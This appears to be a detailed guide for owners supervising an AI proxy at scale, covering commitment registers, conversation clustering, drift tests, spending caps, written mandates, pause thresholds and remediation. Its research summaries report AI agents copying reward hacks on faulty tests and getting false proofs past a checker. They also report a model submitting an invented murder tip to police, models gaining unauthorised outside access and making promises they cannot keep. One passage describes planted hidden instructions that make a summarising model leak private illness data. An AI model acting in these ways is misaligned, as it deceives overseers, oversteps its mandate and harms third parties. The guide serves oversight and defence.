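An owner who reads 120 random conversations a day would see the diet book about 36 times and would only have to notice the repetition. The sponsorship offers are much harder to find this way. Even if the proxy made forty a day, the owner would read two on the same day about once in 250 years.

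### Why comparing pairs fails

The obvious way to find contradictions is to have software compare every conversation with every other. For n conversations, the number of pairs is

n × (n − 1) / 2

which is about 500 billion for a million conversations. The cheapest monitor in the tests by Baidya and colleagues cost 0.00075 cents per check, so checking every pair at that price would cost $3.75 million a day. If the software raised a false alarm on only one pair in a million, the owner would still get 500,000 false alarms a day.

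Comparing conversations in pairs also misses promises that conflict only when added together. If the proxy holds a million conversations a day and promises a 15-minute call with the owner in one of every 1,000, the owner owes 250 hours of calls a day, even though no two of those promises contradict each other.

### A register of commitments

A shared register of promises removes the need to compare every pair of conversations. Before the proxy promises something, such as the March sponsorship, software checks the register to confirm it is still available. A million conversations with one promise each need a million lookups instead of 500 billion comparisons. For calls, the register keeps a running total, and the software blocks new promises once the owner's calendar is full.

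The software has to check the register and enter the promise in a single step, before the proxy sends its reply. With about 3,500 conversations under way at any moment, it could otherwise find the sponsorship free in two of them before recording either promise. The owner also needs to list the limited items in advance, because the software may treat "sole partner for the spring" and "only sponsor in March" as two different things.

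To fill the register, software has to recognise promises in ordinary conversation. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a detector that extracts each promise along with who should act, what they should do and when. It ignores remarks such as "feel free to ask anytime" and records offers separately from promises. A proxy's register would need both, since the forty sponsorships begin as offers.

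The detector was part of a study of promises that an AI system cannot keep, such as a reminder from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests that invite such promises. In 45.9% of their responses, four fairly small models with no tools and no information about their own limits either promised something they could not do or claimed to have done it already. The larger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, but it also judged its own replies. A proxy is especially likely to promise that a human will call back when it has no way to arrange the call. A register would at least show the owner that someone is expecting a call.

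The register should also record whom the proxy promised and whether that person has released it from the promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants in a team chat where the assistant promised a colleague to do a task and someone then cancelled it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, still did the task in 69% of runs when the colleague who had asked for it cancelled. The larger Qwen3.8-27B made the opposite mistake, dropping the task in 89% of runs when a different colleague, who had no right to cancel, told it to.

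A written rule about who may cancel worked better when the assistant also kept a ledger. For the model gpt-6-luna, adding the ledger raised accuracy from 49% to 83%. Each test took place in a single shared chat, so the results don't show how well a ledger would work across a million separate conversations.

### Grouping and summarising conversations

A register helps only with commitments. To notice a slant or a new kind of problem, the owner needs an overview of what the proxy talks about. The best-documented tool for this is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations.

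First, a small AI model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Software then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm uses these numbers to sort the conversations into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each conversation to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats.

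Next, a stronger model reads a sample of the answers from each cluster, compares them with answers from other clusters, and writes a title and short description for the cluster. Finally, the software arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. In Tamkin and colleagues' cost example, 100,000 conversations form 1,000 clusters, which the software combines into 100 larger groups and then into ten. The run costs $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about $490 for a million conversations.

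A proxy's owner could read the ten broadest cluster descriptions each morning, open any that look odd and read a few example conversations from them. Reading the description of every small cluster would be impractical. At 100 conversations per cluster, a million conversations would form 10,000 clusters, and an owner who spent four hours reading would have less than a second and a half for each.

Clio has already found problems that no single conversation revealed. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but the network did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio also showed that Anthropic's flagging software often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation of it.

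To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, and 84% of a second set about harmful subjects. Both figures somewhat overstate how well Clio discovers unexpected topics, because in these tests it received the list of topics and only had to sort its own small clusters into them.

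Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic reports in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* that in 2026 it let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each use the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. Others have adapted the method to AI agents. *TraceDance* (2026) used it to sort 20,000 sessions, half of them from Claude Code, by subject and type of task.

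### What the summaries lose

Rare cases are the first to disappear. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. To protect privacy, it normally drops clusters below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of this minimum. At that size, Clio would drop the forty sponsorship offers even if they formed their own cluster. More likely, they would end up in a larger cluster with a harmless title such as "Discuss podcast advertising".

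An owner can turn the minimum off, as Anthropic does when it looks for abuse. But each conversation belongs to only one cluster, and Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If someone talks to a coach's proxy about a podcast for ten minutes and then mentions thoughts of suicide, the summary could mention only the podcast.

Summaries can also report problems that aren't there. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model told to find a fault in every conversation will find one in every conversation. Its descriptions also tend to exaggerate, so it may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends letting the model answer that there is nothing notable. It also notes that the published accuracy figures apply to topics, and that nobody validated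 Clio's judgements of how an AI behaved.

Wording errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected poor wording had made them misleading. A proxy's owner has an advantage because they can compare a description with a few of the transcripts it is based on.

### Testing for unequal treatment and drift

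Cluster sizes are a poor measure of change. According to Anthropic, two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, so chance alone may explain why a cluster grew by a fifth overnight. To track counts, the owner should use questions with fixed answers, such as "Did the proxy offer a discount?", and word them the same way each time.

Even a reliable count can mislead when the owner compares groups of customers, because different groups ask for different things. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about elder care. If Spanish speakers get fewer discounts from a proxy, they may simply ask about products that are never discounted. Comparing conversations within the same topic helps, but a paired test gives a clearer answer. Software sends the proxy two versions of a message that differ in only one detail, such as the customer's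 name or language, and compares the replies. The owner then doesn't have to collect information about real customers' backgrounds.

Suppose the software sends 200 such pairs, one message in English and one in Spanish. In 170 pairs, the proxy offers a discount to both customers or to neither. In 22 it offers one only to the English speaker, and in 8 only to the Spanish speaker. If language made no difference, the 30 unequal pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The owner could read those 30 pairs in two hours to find out what went wrong. An owner who runs fifty such tests should expect about one result this extreme by chance, so it is worth repeating a test before acting on its result.

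To detect drift, the owner can write answers before launch to, say, 100 questions on which their opinion matters. Each week, software puts the same questions to the proxy several times, and another model compares its replies with the owner's. It should always use the owner's original answers, because comparing the replies with last week's could miss a slow decline. If the proxy agrees with the owner 95% of the time at launch and agreement falls by half a percentage point a week, it will be down to 69% after a year, though no weekly change would have looked alarming.

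The owner's opinions change too, so they should occasionally review the original answers and record any changes. Fixed questions also help separate changes in the proxy from changes in what people ask it. The best time for an extra test is just before and after a software update. For a similar reason, Anthropic chose METR's sample from a period that included the release of a new model.

A drift test won't reveal a slant that was there from the first day. To find the diet book, the owner could have software record any product, person or party the proxy recommends in each conversation, then look at the totals. The owner decides whether 300,000 recommendations a day are too many.

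### Faults that spread between copies

A proxy that holds a million conversations a day runs as thousands of copies at once. If the copies share a memory, or use one another's successful conversations as examples, a fault in one can spread to the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with AI agents that write code.

Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. The rules forbade them to write code just to satisfy the test and required them to report any task they could not complete. In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheating agent in each. Every agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. On the first problem, 11% of the agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three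 rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the shared record cheated too. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 96% copied it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the share to 68%.

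For a proxy, this is a reason to delete a bad reply from the shared memory instead of marking it as wrong, although Vaid did not test deletion. It is also a reason not to save a conversation as an example for other copies just because the customer left happy, since customers can also leave happy after a false promise of a refund.

Warnings worked better if they came early. When a team's record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the record showed the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

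A proxy's faults might spread less easily, for several reasons. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved code with a clear pass or fail. The model also mattered a great deal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On the second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only another agent's written notes, earlier exposure to an accepted cheat made little difference (39% against 32%). Copies that share short notes may therefore be safer than copies that share whole conversations.

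Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematical problems, and one of them found a way to get false proofs past the checker. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for good techniques, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Within 90 minutes of starting, the agents had "solved" every remaining problem. Some agents objected, but Import AI (2026) reports that nobody was actively monitoring the complaints channel.

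It is not always clear how much of this is contagion. In another incident, agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### The privacy of the people spoken to

In all of these checks, software or a person reads what other people have written. Someone who tells a dating coach's proxy about an affair may not expect the coach to read it, let alone the coach's assistant. The simplest safeguard is to tell people at the start of the conversation that the owner and named helpers may read it, and why.

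Whether the owner also needs consent depends on the country and the subject. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent is only one of several legal grounds for handling personal data, so a coach may be able to rely instead on the contract with a subscriber or on a legitimate interest in checking the proxy's work. The rules are stricter for information about health, religion, sex life or political opinions, which particularly affects dating coaches and candidates for office. A business will often need explicit consent to handle such information. About a dozen US states, including California, require everyone on a voice call to agree to a recording. A subscriber's consent doesn't cover other people they discuss, such as a former partner.

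Regardless of what the law allows, the owner can do most of the work without opening a transcript. They can start with counts and cluster descriptions, and read a full conversation only if it is in the random sample, software has flagged it, someone has complained about it, or its cluster looks wrong. Software can remove names before anyone reads a conversation, and log who opened which ones.

Aggregation removes a lot of private information. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained details that could identify a person or a small group. That fell to 1.5% after the first summary, and none of the final cluster descriptions contained such details.

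This protection can fail if someone attacks it. Annamalai and colleagues ran a copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones. They assumed an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker wrote fake conversations designed to land in the same cluster as that person's, with hidden instructions for the summarising model to reveal the person's illness. The attack worked on up to 65% of the target conversations, though on a smaller share when the total number of conversations was larger.

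Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against its own system. An attacker would not know when a study was taking place, and the fake conversations would have to be among the few that Anthropic samples at random. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London could not identify anyone from the summaries Anthropic released. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not allow for attackers who plant conversations. A proxy's owner who summarises every conversation every day would have neither of these protections, so they should keep the descriptions private. A stranger's hidden instructions could also make a description false, as well as make it reveal private information.

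Google researchers have developed a version with a mathematical guarantee, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present in *Urania*. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results hardly depend on any one conversation. For any two sets of conversations, x and x′, that differ by a single conversation, and any set of possible results E, the method M must satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

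The smaller the privacy parameters ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn about any single conversation from the results. The model that writes the descriptions receives only common keywords from each cluster, not the conversations themselves.

The privacy guarantee makes the summaries much less detailed. At the weakest privacy setting that Liu and colleagues tested, the summaries covered 72% of the topics that an ordinary Clio-like system found. At the strongest, they covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The guarantee also applies to single conversations, so it gives less protection to someone who talks to the proxy every day. An owner could reasonably use this method for figures they publish or show to a sponsor, but it would hide most of the unusual clusters they need to find faults.

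## What to forbid in advance, when to stop and how to put things right

Even good checks miss some faults. In the running example, a flagger with 90% recall misses ten of the day's 100 serious faults, and an owner who relied on random reading alone would first come across one after about 8,300 had occurred. The owner can correct a wrong price next week, but if the proxy has told someone to stop taking insulin, a correction the next morning may come too late. The owner has to prevent faults of that kind, however rare, by limiting what the proxy may do.

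### Sorting the proxy's powers

For each thing the proxy can do, the owner can ask how much harm a mistake would cause and whether they could undo it. Undoing a mistake means putting the other person back roughly where they would have been without it.

| Power | Can the owner undo a mistake? | Likely harm | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing published material | Mostly, with a correction | Small | Allow |
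| Granting refunds of up to $50 | Yes, by paying | Small each time, large in total | Cap |
| Agreeing to a sponsorship | Yes, at a cost | Large | Require approval |
| Advising someone to change their medicine | Often not | Large | Bar |

A ban works best when the software cannot do the forbidden thing. A proxy with no connection to the owner's bank account cannot pay anyone. But the owner cannot block a subject this way, since anyone can bring up their medicine. Suppose 1,000 people a day do so, the proxy gives 1% of them bad advice, and software that checks each reply stops 90% of the bad ones. One bad reply a day still gets through. The owner could reduce this further by having the proxy answer such messages with a fixed reply written by a person, such as advice to ask a pharmacist.

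Caps suit powers that do little harm with each use but could do a lot in total. If a software error made the proxy offer everyone a $50 refund, a million conversations could cost $50 million in a day. A cap of $5,000 a day on all refunds together would limit the loss to that amount. The payment software should enforce this cap, because one copy of the proxy may not know what the others have promised. An owner who checks the total only once a week could lose $35,000 before noticing, so the right cap depends on how often someone checks.

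Few of the actions AI agents take today seem to be irreversible. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that 0.8% of 998,481 agent actions taken through Anthropic's public API appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. In the running example, with one action per conversation, 0.8% would be 8,000 actions a day, and approving them would take 267 hours. An owner therefore has to bar or cap most irreversible actions, and can approve only a few.

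Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. By that standard, everything a proxy says is irreversible, because nobody can unsend a reply. A more useful test for the owner is whether they can undo a reply's consequences.

### Making approvals fit the day

Approvals come out of the same four hours as reading. If each item takes two minutes, the owner has to keep within this limit:

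approvals + marked conversations + random readings ≤ 120

Suppose the owner wants to read 60 random conversations and 40 marked ones, which leaves time for 20 approvals. On a typical day last month, 100 people asked for a refund, 85 of them for $50 or less, and five companies asked about sponsorship. The proxy can settle the 85 small refunds, which total at most $4,250, under the daily cap. The other 15 refunds and the five sponsorship inquiries go to the owner.

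Larger decisions may take longer than two minutes. At ten minutes each, the 20 approvals would take 200 minutes and leave time for only 20 readings. The owner could then raise the refund limit, or have the proxy send companies to an application form instead of discussing terms.

If 60 requests arrive on a busy day, the owner should decide the 20 most important and let the others wait or lapse. Approving all 60 would use up half the day's budget and encourage approval fatigue. The proxy should tell people from the start that it cannot promise anything until the owner agrees, so that they know to treat no answer as a refusal.

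### A written mandate

The owner should write these limits down in a mandate, a document that lists what the proxy may do, up to what amount, and when it must ask. Listing what the proxy may do is safer than listing what it may not, as an Anthropic test in July 2026 showed. The company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form with an invented sighting near the scene.

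The model didn't recognise a false murder tip as destructive, though it might have. Instructions that allowed only reading and searching would have forbidden using the form, even though nobody had thought of police tips.

Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, a company whose AI prescribes acne treatments, lists what is permitted. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's legal relief covers only the services in its written proposal, and all parties must sign any change. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

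A proxy's mandate could be much shorter. For refunds, it might let the proxy grant up to $50 within 30 days of purchase, require approval for larger amounts, and set a date for the owner to review the rule. Vague wording is risky. Anthropic describes a programming agent whose user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of code). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

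*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studies what goes wrong when people delegate tasks to agents. It uses a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and finds 4,367 that describe an agent departing from what its user expected. It sorts the 6,623 failures in these posts into 23 kinds. Ignoring an explicit instruction made up 13% of the failures, working outside the task 7.5%, and taking a consequential step without asking 4.2%. Asking too often made up only 1.2%. These are shares of complaints, mostly about programming, so they don't show how often agents fail.

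Mittal and colleagues then showed examples of these failures to 73 experienced users. The kinds they rated as more serious were generally also the ones they thought harder to notice, including acting without permission and getting round security controls. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and the study asked how noticeable they thought it was without testing whether they could spot it. Before seeing the examples, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure from their own experience. An owner who writes a mandate from memory will probably leave things out too, and should go through complaints and old conversations first.

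The lasting remedy users proposed most often was changing the agent's instructions, at 36%. When an agent had exceeded its authority, they tended to propose changing its permissions instead. Changing permissions is the better remedy for serious problems, because an agent that ignored one instruction may ignore the next.

For consequential tasks, Mittal and colleagues suggest a dry run, which previews what the agent would do. An owner could give a proxy a new mandate, test it on the customers' messages from 120 old conversations and see what it promises. To check what an agent did during a task, they recommend relying on evidence from the system instead of the agent's own report, so an owner who wants to know how many refunds the proxy granted should look at the payment records.

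### Approving less and interrupting more

As people gain experience with the programming agent Claude Code, they manually approve fewer of its actions and interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's autonomy study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns (stretches of work between stops), and experienced users in about 9%.

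Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. It advises against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. There is a good case for this, since a harmless action takes as long to approve as a dangerous one, whereas interrupting takes time only when the user sees something to change.

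The study is weaker evidence that intervention is safe, because it counts interruptions but not the mistakes that users failed to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%. A proxy's owner also can't test a promise or a piece of advice the way a programmer can run code to see whether it works.

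A proxy's owner also has to be watching to intervene, and they are asleep or busy for most of the day. Interrupting 9% of ten million daily replies would mean stepping in 900,000 times a day. The agent can help by stopping itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

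Software therefore has to make most of the interruptions when an AI acts as a proxy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens and ends the task, even if nobody is awake, and it also alerts a human.

An owner can also make the proxy's powers depend on whether the owner is paying attention. If the owner hasn't opened the review queue for 24 hours, the proxy could lose the power to grant refunds until they do. Trains have long had a similar device, which applies the brakes if the driver stops responding.

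### Releasing a proxy in stages

An owner can start with few conversations and close review, then allow more as evidence builds. Utah is trying this with Nolla's prescriptions in a one-year pilot that ends in October 2027. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample once a week.

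The plan allows more risk as the evidence improves. If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 patients, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3%. At most about 15 of the 500 patients in the second stage would then get a bad prescription, and a physician would normally see each one within a day. After 600 patients without a serious error, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.5%. The pilot also keeps the stakes low by covering only creams and other treatments for the skin and excluding severe acne.

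These stages depend only on the number of patients. A proxy's owner who copied the plan should also require good results, such as no serious fault in the previous stage, before moving on.

Nolla appears to have published no results from the pilot by early December 2026. It says clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, there would be fewer than four disagreements in the first 100 patients.

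Results are available from an older Utah pilot, in which an AI made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed 91% of the time. A second physician reviewed the disagreements, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. When the AI did not recommend renewal, physicians considered it overly cautious 31% of the time.

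The 97% is generous because only the disagreements got a second review, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although Utah has started an independent review. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers did find possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to misuse the system.

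Seven months after the pilot began, physicians were still approving every renewal, so a first stage can take much longer than its number of patients suggests. In April, Utah's medical licensing board had called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. It worried that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The board also said it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. The state kept the pilot running and set up a working group with the board.

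For a proxy, the owner can use the evidence so far to decide how many conversations it may hold. A cautious rule is to allow only as many as the owner could put right at the highest fault rate that the evidence still permits. After n random readings without a serious fault, that rate is about 3/n. If a repair takes ten minutes, the owner could make 24 in a four-hour day, so

conversations a day × 3/n ≤ 24

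This allows 8n conversations a day after n clean readings. The proxy could hold 960 a day after 120 clean readings and 24,000 a day after 3,000. To reach a million a day, the owner would need 125,000 clean readings, which would take almost three years at 120 a day. Major software updates would set the count back.

The owner can apply this rule to each power separately. The proxy could discuss old podcast episodes with everyone from the start, but hold only 960 conversations a day in which it may grant refunds. When applying the rule to refunds, the owner would count only readings of refund conversations.

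### When to pause the proxy

The owner should decide before launch what would make them pause the proxy, because on a bad day they may be tempted to wait. Suppose they read 120 random conversations a day and pause if at least three contain a serious fault. If p is the true fault rate, the chance of a pause on any given day is

1 − (1 − p)¹²⁰ − 120p(1 − p)¹¹⁹ − 7,140p²(1 − p)¹¹⁸

The three subtracted terms are the chances of finding no faults, exactly one and exactly two. There are 7,140 ways to choose two conversations out of 120.

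| True fault rate | Faulty conversations a day | Chance of a pause each day | Average wait for a pause |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 100 | almost zero | almost 10,000 years |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 0.2% | about 500 days |
| 1% | 10,000 | 12% | 8 days |
| 2% | 20,000 | 43% | 2 days |
| 5% | 50,000 | 94% | 1 day |

If the fault rate stayed at 0.2%, which the owner considers acceptable, they would pause the proxy needlessly about once in 500 days. If the rate jumped to 5%, they would have about a 94% chance of pausing it on the first day. They wouldn't have to finish the day's reading to do so, because the third fault, which triggers the pause, would come after an average of 60 readings, or two hours.

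This rule protects against sudden disasters but not against rare faults. If the fault rate rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, the rule would lead to a pause only about once in ten years. The rule also relies on the owner recognising every fault. If the fault rate were 5% and the owner recognised a third of the faults, the chance of a pause on the first day would be only 32%.

A weekly limit would help with the cases in between. Suppose the owner also pauses the proxy after finding six faults in a week's 840 readings. At a fault rate of 1%, the chance of a pause in any week would be about 84%, compared with 59% under the daily rule. At 0.2%, the weekly limit would cause a needless pause about once every two and a half years.

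Only faults found in random readings should count towards either limit. If most of the conversations the flagger marks are faulty, counting those too would lead to a pause almost every day. An owner who reads 60 random conversations a day could pause at two faults instead of three. The chance of a pause on the first day would then be 81% if 5% of conversations were faulty, and a needless pause would happen about every 150 days if 0.2% were.

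Some events should trigger a pause the first time they happen. A single reply advising someone to stop a prescribed medicine is enough to block that subject until the owner knows how it got through. A sudden jump in marked conversations should also trigger a pause. So should a failure of the flagger or the archive, because without either one the owner can't see what the proxy is doing.

A pause can cover only part of what the proxy does. If the faults are all about refunds, the software can withdraw the proxy's power to give them within seconds and leave the other conversations alone. A needless pause then does little harm, so the owner can set a stricter limit. The owner should also decide in advance what has to happen before the proxy gets the power back. After the false murder tip and similar incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could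 confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

### Putting things right

A fault found by chance probably occurred in many other conversations too, so the owner should search all the logs for it. Suppose the proxy told a customer that they had 90 days to ask for a refund, when the real limit is 30. A text search for "90 days" will find some of the other cases. To find those with different wording, such as "three months", the owner can have an AI model read every refund conversation since the last software update, and earlier ones if the mistake turns out to be older.

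A search can easily miss part of the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for security tests in which Claude had gained access to outside systems without permission. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but it missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August, while preparing transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR, and found a fourth case in it.

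Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, as many as the proxy in the running example would produce in 16 months. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. A proxy's owner should likewise check that a search finds the faults they already know about. Before starting, they should list every place that holds conversations, including voice recordings.

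Next, the owner should correct the cause before writing to anyone. Otherwise, people who reply to the apology may get the same false promise from the proxy. If the proxy learned the 90 days from an old web page, the owner has to remove that page from its material and then test the proxy with refund questions worded in many ways. The faulty conversations can also become test cases for the flagger.

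The owner then has to tell the people affected, and Anthropic was slow to do this with the false murder tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model submitted the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

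The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Both can be right, because the tip did little harm, but only because of a spam filter. Without the filter, investigators could have spent time on an invented witness, since Anthropic's own checks came more than two months too late to prevent it.

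An owner has much more control over how quickly they tell people about a fault than over how quickly they find it. In Philadelphia, people were told nine days after the fault was found. An owner could set a limit of one hour if someone may be in danger and one day if money is involved. The message should explain what the proxy got wrong, what the correct answer is and how to reach a human. If the proxy gave dangerous advice, the owner should phone if possible, without waiting for the search to finish.

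Finally, the owner has to decide which promises to honour. Suppose the search finds that 3,000 people heard about the 90 days, and 400 of them then bought a $60 course. Those 400 may have relied on the promise, so the owner should honour it, at a cost of up to $24,000. The other 2,600 have not bought anything, so the owner can usually withdraw the promise by sending them the correct terms before they buy, unless the law requires more.

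Handling all 3,000 cases individually would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. Most people can get a standard message, which leaves the owner time for those with unusual losses. The owner cannot keep some promises in full. If the proxy has offered 40 companies the only sponsorship in March, the owner can honour only one offer and must apologise to the other 39, and perhaps compensate any that have already spent money on it.

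The owner cannot put things right for people they cannot contact. Someone who talked to the proxy anonymously on a website may never see a correction, so the owner may be unable to fix even a wrong refund date. The proxy should therefore make promises only to people who have left contact details.
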